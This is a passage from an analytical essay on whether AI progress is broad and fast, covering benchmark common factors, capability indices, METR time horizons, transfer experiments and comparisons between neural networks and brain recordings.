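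His description of the gaps in 2016 is a better test than the number. He said unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels, might prove very difficult and slow the field dramatically. Pretraining has since allowed models to learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text without labels. The other gap was symbolic and logical reasoning. Reasoning models now write difficult proofs and programs, and developers got both abilities largely from the same kind of training. Neither gap required the long series of separate inventions for separate fields that the specialised view would have predicted.

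The rest of the forecast is unsettled. AI systems have outscored the best human contestants in programming and earned full marks in an elite mathematics contest, but they have not yet caused a change comparable to the industrial revolution. If such a change requires several more methods as important as pretraining, Karnofsky's upper limit of three was too low. He called the idea only a possibility, so even if the forecast failed completely, that would not show he was unreasonable.

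## Whether progress comes quickly and on many tasks together

Karnofsky's second expectation was that progress would be rapid and broad. Even if a few general methods are enough for most intellectual work, progress could still be slow or reach one profession at a time. Researchers can judge its speed by giving the same tests to successive AI models. To judge its breadth, they have to compare results across different tests, because an improvement in one underlying ability should raise scores on all of them.

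### How to find a common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called g for general intelligence, explained the pattern. AI models show the same pattern on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them.

A common way to measure it is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one model to another. The scores below are invented:

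| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading | Common factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −29 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 29 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 41 |

The last column comes from three steps:

1. Subtract the average from every score. Here the average is 50 on each test. If some tests had a wider spread of scores than others, one would also rescale them.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted sum vary as much as possible, with the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The answer is 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the other two. Model D, for example, gets 0.61 × 30 + 0.56 × 10 + 0.56 × 30 ≈ 41.
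3. Compare variances. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 500 for each test, which makes 1,500 in total. The variance of the common factor is about 1,235, so it explains 82% of the total.

Another 13% comes from the difference between coding and reading, since C is better at coding and D at reading. The calculation would give the same 82% whether one ability produced all three scores or three teams each worked on a different skill.

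### What the studies found

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. In late 2025, its analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the underlying data, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Missing scores were estimated from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, for example 0.30 for a test of difficult science questions and 0.23 for a test of repairing real software.

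The second component was borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. Its meaning was unclear until a colleague of the author said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The author thinks Anthropic probably made Claude this way on purpose, because the company concentrated on programming agents.

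Other studies found a larger common factor:

- In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac put it at 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. Their sample contained 591 models.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75%.
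- David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. He gives the usual figure for people as 40–60%.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study by Burnell and colleagues, instead found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests, since no one knows which set of tests would cover all the relevant abilities of an AI system.

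The percentages also depend on arithmetic that has little to do with intelligence. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, where 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, the first component explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r)/K

of the variance. In a separate comparison of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different tests give. For 15 tests, the formula turns this into 75%. Tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for tests in different categories. Knowing how a model does at mathematics therefore tells one almost as much about its coding as another coding test would.

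### Why one factor need not mean one ability

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can create a strong correlation. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that developers improve both every year. If T is the variance that comes from this shared trend and S is the variance specific to each skill, the correlation between them is

T/(T + S).

Among models from a five-year period, T might be 9 and S might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models from a single year, the trend covers a fifth of the range, so its variance is a twenty-fifth as large. T falls to 0.36 and the correlation to 0.26, although the skills are the same.

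Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Some tests cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Tests that cover only models released since December 2024 could more easily rank them differently.

David Krakauer tried to reduce the problem by analysing shorter periods separately. On four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models were becoming more specialised even as they improved overall. But the last group contained only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the common factor has to explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. Krakauer calls the result provisional.

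Shared data can have the same effect as a shared trend. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a collection with more good mathematics may also contain more good code. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and try to raise their models' scores on all of them.

Psychologists have argued about a similar alternative for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each mental test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If two tests each use 50 of these abilities equally and have 25 in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5. A common factor will appear across many such tests even if the mind has no general ability. Minsky's society of agents could therefore produce a strong g, as could the reusable building blocks that Marcus and colleagues proposed for the cortex.

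Epoch AI describes two possible worlds for AI. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Claude's unusual profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because concentrating on programming agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics.

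### How fast scores have risen

Epoch AI calls its combined score the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models rarely take all the same tests, so the index has to allow for how difficult each one is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The expected score is then roughly

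1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where s determines how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It rose from 136.6 for o1-mini that month to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the index was new, Epoch AI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete doubled for each 5-point gain. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every four months.

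A composite index cannot show whether every skill improved, because strong gains in some subjects can outweigh weak ones in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared four measures. Progress had sped up on three: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a combined mathematics index. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, where a straight line fitted the results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI notes that the first three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change there.

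Two difficult benchmarks show the fastest gains. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure that Latent Space also reports. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections cannot account for most of the rise. Even if half of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model in 2025 would have solved only about 10% of the rest.

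ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best score was 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the March score, but it is still an enormous gain in six months. With OpenAI's features, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautions that the test's closed and predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

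AI may also be making AI progress faster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully judge the conclusion that progress could keep accelerating.

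### Behind in level or behind in rate?

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human professionals take to do tasks that the model succeeds at on half of its attempts. METR (2026) reports that the longest horizon on its tests, which mostly cover software and research skills, doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. It has grown faster since 2024.

AI may be weaker in one field than in another only because progress there started later, and it may be improving just as quickly. Suppose its horizon in the weaker field is 100 times shorter. Reaching the stronger field's current horizon takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the weaker field stays a little over two years behind. If the weaker field's horizon doubles more slowly than the stronger field's, the lag grows.

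METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made this comparison with data from other benchmarks. Horizons were roughly an hour or more for mathematics contests, science questions and programming, but only a few minutes, up to about 100 times shorter, for operating a computer by screen and mouse. Horizons in most fields nevertheless grew exponentially and at broadly similar rates, a finding that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* confirms. Self-driving was an exception, at about 0.6 doublings a year. If another field's horizon doubled three times a year, the ratio of its horizon to self-driving's would grow about fivefold every year.

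Time horizons are imprecise, so small differences between fields mean little. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from less than two hours to more than 20. The newest models are even harder to measure because they can do most of METR's tasks. The title of METR's latest review describes both problems: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

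Computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, completed 65.7%. Failures fell by a fifth, and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. These are the developer's own figures, from a newer test than the one METR used, so they do not show how much of the hundredfold gap remains. They do suggest that computer use started late but is not improving especially slowly.

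### Reliability

Many jobs require better than a 50% chance of success. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b,

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls off. Suppose that h is 16 hours and b is 1. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

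In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, but it doubled at nearly the same rate. At that rate, models would reach 80% reliability on a task a little more than two doublings after reaching 50%. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real internal research tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied.

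OpenAI's agents have nevertheless improved at such work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports these success rates on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents:

| Length of the task for a person | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By autumn, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had at least roughly doubled in well under a year. But they still failed at most tasks of both lengths. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if employees tried harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned to choose suitable ones.

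The average combines very different success rates within one profession. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. All four tasks involve computers and AI, so success rates can vary as much within a field that looks uniform from outside as they do across the whole economy.

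### Other work, robots and learning on the job

AI systems score lower on tests based on paid work than in mathematics contests. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. This share is still low, but it is more than six times the earlier one. The Center also gave the newer models better agent software, so not all of the gain came from the models.

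A capable AI can still score low because one serious mistake may spoil a whole project. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and the AI meets each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. If the probability rises to 95%, the share of perfect projects triples to 36%. This may be why the best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks in a test of knowledge work that The Decoder reported on in August 2026. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

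Even these tests may be easier than real jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. Brand and Burnham expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but they do not expect the scores to show that AI can take over a whole digital profession. Later that year, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that led its capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

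Robots can now do some factory work reliably. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This single result from one kind of job does not show how much other physical work the system could do, or how quickly it is improving. AI is clearly less capable in robotics than in mathematics, but it is uncertain whether it is also improving more slowly there.

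It is also hard to measure how well AI learns on the job, an ability Sutton considers essential. METR says its time horizons describe roughly what a new employee or an outside contractor could do without knowing the background. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. On ARC-AGI-3, models have rapidly become better at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game in one session, but a one-session test can't measure whether they could get to know clients and colleagues over time, as a new employee does.

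### Does training in one subject help with others?

Experiments on transfer provide better evidence than correlations between benchmarks, because researchers choose what the model learns and then test it on something else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, evaluated more than 20 openly available reasoning models that did very well on mathematics. It tested whether they had also improved at other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science questions and planning, and at tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

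They measured this with a Transferability Index, which in simplified form is

average relative gain on the other tasks ÷ average relative gain on mathematics × 100.

For example, if training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 60, the relative gain is 50%. If its score on other tasks rises from 50 to 60, a gain of 20%, the index is 40. If that score instead falls to 45, a loss of 10%, the index is −20.

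The gains transferred in some models but not in others. Because the models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other areas, while supervised fine-tuning often caused it to lose some of its general abilities.

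The researchers found that supervised fine-tuning changed the models' internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model already does sometimes, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes it imitate another writer's way of working in every sentence. Two developers could therefore use the same mathematics problems and see very different amounts of transfer, depending on their training method.

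Transfer also depends on the subject. In another 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas and used reinforcement learning to train models on different selections of them. The models improved easily at mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other areas. To improve substantially at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common in that data, they needed training in those areas.

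These results suggest that much of a model's generality comes from pretraining. Practice in one field can help a model use knowledge it already has of another, but it helps much less where that knowledge is missing. However, both studies used small models and far less reinforcement learning than leading laboratories do, so they can't show whether transfer is stronger in larger models.

WeirdML provides an indirect test with the leading models. If the reinforcement learning behind their gains in mathematics and programming had improved a general ability to solve problems, one would expect their WeirdML scores to have accelerated too. They did not, and Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained the models for such a restricted setting. ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence of a general improvement, since its environments are meant to be new to the models. But a developer can build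 thousands of similar games for training, and outsiders don't know how many OpenAI used.

### Paying for each field separately

AI could improve at many tasks at once, even with very little transfer between them, if developers prepared data for each one. Developers do invest heavily in such data. Epoch AI points to the reinforcement-learning environments they collect for particular industries, and considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's profile. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that it trained the model to follow the conventions of fields such as law, sales, finance and accounting. On one test of legal assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate was more than double that of Claude Fable 5.2. The announcement does not separate the effect of training on legal work from that of general improvement.

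Spending on data for each field does not prove that transfer is weak. A company might buy legal data for the last few percentage points of performance, even if general training provided most of the ability. Developers could also buy data in many fields because practice in one helps with the others.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that developers cannot have trained for, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. Outsiders would struggle to run this test well because they don't know what the models saw in training. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on also attract more attention, so models seem to fail to transfer skills to new tasks more often than they do.

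A laboratory could get a clearer answer by leaving out a field on purpose. It would train two copies of a model with the same total amount of computation. One copy would receive all the usual data and environments, and the other would receive everything except those for, say, accounting. The share of the improvement in accounting that came from transfer would be

(score without accounting data − starting score) ÷ (score with accounting data − starting score).

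Suppose the starting score is 20% and the fully trained copy reaches 60%. If the copy trained without accounting data reaches 50%, three-quarters of the gain came from transfer. If it reaches 22%, only a twentieth came from transfer, and the rest depended on accounting data. Because accounting shares a lot with finance and arithmetic, the laboratory would have to repeat the test with many fields, including some unlike anything else in the training data. It would also have to remove any accounting problems from its other training data.

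It would also be useful to know how much data each new field requires. If a model needs 100,000 practice problems for the tenth profession but only 1,000 to reach the same standard in the hundredth, it is learning something that carries over between professions, even if it never does well without examples. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If every profession needs 100,000, progress depends on how fast developers can produce the problems and check the answers.

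In that case, progress could still be fast and broad for as long as developers can afford it. AI agents that build training environments would make it cheaper, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at such work only 29% of the time in autumn 2026. Fields with plentiful records and answers that a computer can check would improve together, while work whose results take years to judge would lag. The gains in data would then come separately, as Hanson pictures, even though one learning method used all of the data.

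## What the brain and AI can show about each other

People who change careers don't need 100,000 marked exercises to get started, so AI researchers look to the brain for evidence that a better general method is possible. Some also use the success of AI to infer how the brain must work. Both inferences have some force, but people often conclude too much from each.

### From the brain to machines

If the brain learns with a few general algorithms, then a compact general learner is possible, because everyone is born with one. But researchers would still not know when they will find the algorithms. Similarly, leaves show that fuel can be made from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, but chemists still have no cheap way to do it. It also would not mean that current AI methods resemble the brain's. Byrnes, for example, thinks the brain has a simple core algorithm that language models lack. And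 if much of the brain's learning depends on cost functions built in by evolution, as Marblestone suggests, engineers would have to include them or find a substitute.

Even if the brain consists of many specialised mechanisms, general methods could still work in AI. A solar panel works differently from a leaf, yet it turns a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than most plants do. Some methods that AI developers use also could not have evolved. No animal could read a trillion words, so the fact that none learns this way is little evidence about whether the method would work in AI.

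Someone can believe that the brain uses few algorithms without believing that the cortex is uniform, and Marblestone said he might hold this view. He thought Minsky's Society of Mind was consistent with a small number of learning and developmental principles that interact in complicated ways. Differences between cortical areas are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the brain uses few algorithms, and even weaker evidence against general methods in AI.

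### From machines to the brain

The success of general methods in AI is evidence that the brain uses a few general algorithms only to the extent that this success was more likely if the brain does use them than if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the dispute over AlphaGo Zero.

Suppose that three people each start with a probability of 50% for F but disagree about how likely AI's success was if F is false. The numbers are purely illustrative:

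| Person | Chance of AI's success if F is true | Chance if F is false | New probability of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Ben | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Cleo | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Ana thinks that general AI methods would have worked just as well whatever the brain is like, so their success doesn't change her opinion of the brain. Cleo thinks their success would have been surprising if the brain were a patchwork.

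Something like Ben's position seems the most reasonable. If the world has structure that a general learner can exploit, evolution may have found such a learner too, which is a reason to expect F and S to go together. But backpropagation came largely from mathematics, and today's AI systems depend on more data than any animal receives. These systems could easily have succeeded even if evolution had solved the same problems in another way.

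Ben also shouldn't count successes in language, images and speech as three independent pieces of evidence. All three owe much to the same discovery, that large networks trained by backpropagation work well, so the first success already provides most of the evidence. Treating them as independent would raise his probability to 70%, which is too high.

A detailed resemblance between trained networks and brains could be more informative than the networks' success at tasks alone. Researchers have looked for one by testing how well the activity inside a network predicts the activity of neurons.

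### Predicting the visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, an area important for recognising objects. The animals saw 5,760 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers showed the same images to artificial networks and predicted each site's response with a weighted sum,

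predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each a is the activity of one unit in the network. They chose the weights using some of the images and tested the predictions on others.

Across thousands of networks, those that were better at sorting the objects into categories also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among those from a search for good categorisers, although the search used no neural data. Yamins and colleagues then built a four-layer network that matched people on several recognition tasks. After allowing for noise, its top layer predicted 48.5% of the variance in the IT responses, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. It also predicted the responses better than a hypothetical observer who knew every object's category, so it had captured more about the neurons than which categories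 they prefer.

This is impressive, but it is not evidence that the brain and the networks share a learning rule. In the experiment with thousands of networks, the researchers drew the connection weights at random and varied 57 other settings, such as the number of layers. The networks' resemblance to IT cortex therefore came from their design, not from backpropagation. Yamins and colleagues conclude that pressure to perform well shaped the visual system, but that pressure could have acted through either evolution or learning. A purpose-built visual system might resemble a good vision network as closely as one produced by general learning.

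*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, 2023) reported that newer networks predicted IT cortex less well as they became more accurate. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark, rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half of the neural variance, then fell.

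Linsley and his co-authors found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks on other recordings from IT cortex. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people do and four did better. One of the four, released in 2023, matched the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

A likely reason is that the newer networks rely on different clues from people. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise an object, and the researchers compared these with the parts that mattered most to each network. The most accurate networks made more use of backgrounds, textures and labels in the picture. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to use the parts people had marked, the networks became better at predicting activity in IT cortex. This fits Marblestone's idea that training signals matter as much as the learning rule, since the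 same kind of network became more brain-like when its training goal changed.

A model that accurately predicts brain activity can still mislead researchers about how the brain works. In vision networks, early layers tend to match early visual areas and later layers match higher ones, which suggests that the brain needs a similar hierarchy. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training networks directly on brain scans from four visual areas. A network with a single series of layers learned a hierarchy, but one with a separate branch for each area predicted the scans accurately without learning one. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, which also fitted networks to brain scans, notes that many different networks can be consistent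 with the same data.

### Predicting the brain's response to language

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people reading or listening. It divided the correlation between predicted and actual activity by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach with such noisy data. GPT2-xl, a transformer that predicts the next word, scored best overall. The last column below shows its score multiplied by the ceiling.

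| What people read or heard | Recording | Ceiling | GPT2-xl's score | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages | Brain scan | 0.32 | nearly 100% | 0.32 |
| Separate sentences | Electrodes | 0.17 | nearly 100% | 0.17 |
| Five-minute stories | Brain scan | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 |

A model can therefore score near 100% while accounting for only about 10% of the variance in the recordings, which is what a correlation of 0.32 amounts to. The rest may be mostly noise, but it may also contain brain activity that these measurements are too crude to pick out.

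Schrimpf and colleagues found that the better a language model predicted the next word, the better it matched the brain, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks showed no such relationship. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also organised around prediction. But models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, still matched the brain well above chance, so part of the match came from the models' design.

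Antonello and Huth offer a different explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. According to the summary in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the match depends less on the training task than on how general the resulting representations are. Next-word prediction might produce features useful for many purposes, and the brain might acquire similar features in another way.

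Two results from 2026 support different conclusions. One, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, put language models through stricter tests. It compared their predictions with those from simpler features, checked whether they reproduced the patterns that different people's brains share, and measured them against how well one brain predicts another. None of the models passed, and the controls could explain the apparent successes.

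*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) instead changed the models, training some to match brain recordings less well while keeping their general ability to model language, and others as a control. The models that matched the brain less well did worse on tests of linguistic ability, and models trained to match it better improved. This suggests that the information shared with the brain is useful for language, though training that removes one kind of information may damage others. The results do not show that the model and the brain acquired the shared information by the same learning rule.

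### Do different networks arrive at the same representation?

Huh and colleagues argue that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind what people perceive. If networks with different designs and data all came to represent the world in the same way, the brain might represent it that way too.

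A network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, and things it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to the language model. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. If two of the ten match, the score is 0.2.

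Better language models agreed more with vision models, although they had learned only from text. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for this:

- Few representations are good for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- Larger networks are more likely to be able to find the best representation.
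- Networks tend to prefer simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

They also show mathematically how text and images could lead to the same result. Some networks learn to make the similarity of two things, a and b, equal to

log[P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))],

up to a constant. Suppose that waves and boats each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.01%, so the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, with nothing lost in either, both would give the same counts and therefore the same similarity. Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

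The highest agreement between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1. That is about 16 times what chance would produce, but on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that such agreement is coarse. In a small collection, both models may place a car nearest to the only other car. In a large one, a vision model may place it nearest to a car in the same pose, while a language model places it nearest to a car of the same make. When they compared the pictures and captions with 15 million others instead of 1,024, the score based on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the score based on the nearest 1% of the collection stayed stable. They also found that the rise in agreement levels off with recent language models.

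Another difficulty is that some measures rise with a network's size even when nothing real is shared. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 40 layers each offer 1,600 chances of a lucky result. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They found the score, t, that shuffled data rarely exceed, and calculated

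corrected score = (original score − t) ÷ (1 − t),

or zero if the result is negative. For example, an original score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if t is 0.30.

After this correction, the evidence for convergence depended on how agreement was measured. With CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) objects that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret.

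In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) think the critics disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection tests finer distinctions, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction for the best match can also distort a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and overall agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the correlation stayed positive. They therefore consider convergence in the overall arrangement an open question.

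Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models were more alike on CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). CKA is sensitive to network size, so the exact figures call for some caution, but they are a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that networks have learned the same facts about the world. The study also found that models were most alike in how they processed their input, and that their agreement was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

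The safest conclusion is that different networks share some coarse structure. This supports the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, because it suggests that pictures and text contain common patterns that one kind of learner can find. It is much weaker evidence about the brain's algorithms, because if reality leads every good learner to the same representation, learners with completely different rules should reach it too. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks, since a system with one narrow job may do better with shortcuts.

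According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis implies that if brains share the same representation, larger models should match brain data better, as should models trained on more tasks or on several kinds of data. Schrimpf and colleagues found that larger language models did match better. But among the more accurate vision networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, neither size nor the variety of the training data explained how well a network matched IT cortex.

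### Could the brain use something like backpropagation?

Direct evidence about the brain's learning rule would be more useful than a comparison of finished representations. Neuroscientists long dismissed backpropagation as biologically implausible, partly because of how it calculates the error for a hidden unit. Suppose that a hidden unit sends signals to two output units through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and that their errors are 1 and 2. Ignoring a factor for the unit's own response, its share of the error is

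0.5 × 1 + (−0.2) × 2 = 0.1.

A computer can look up the two weights. In a brain, they would be the strengths of synapses on other cells. Signals cross those synapses in only one direction, so the error would have to return along other connections of matching strength. Many proposed solutions also required the brain to alternate between a phase for processing signals and a phase for learning.

Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*, proposed a circuit that needs no separate phases. It uses the fact that a pyramidal cell receives different signals on different branches:

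1. Signals from a lower area arrive on branches near the cell body, and signals from a higher area arrive on distant branches.
2. Nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict the signals from the higher area and cancel them out.
3. When the higher area receives a new teaching signal, the cancellation is no longer complete. What remains on the distant branches is the error.
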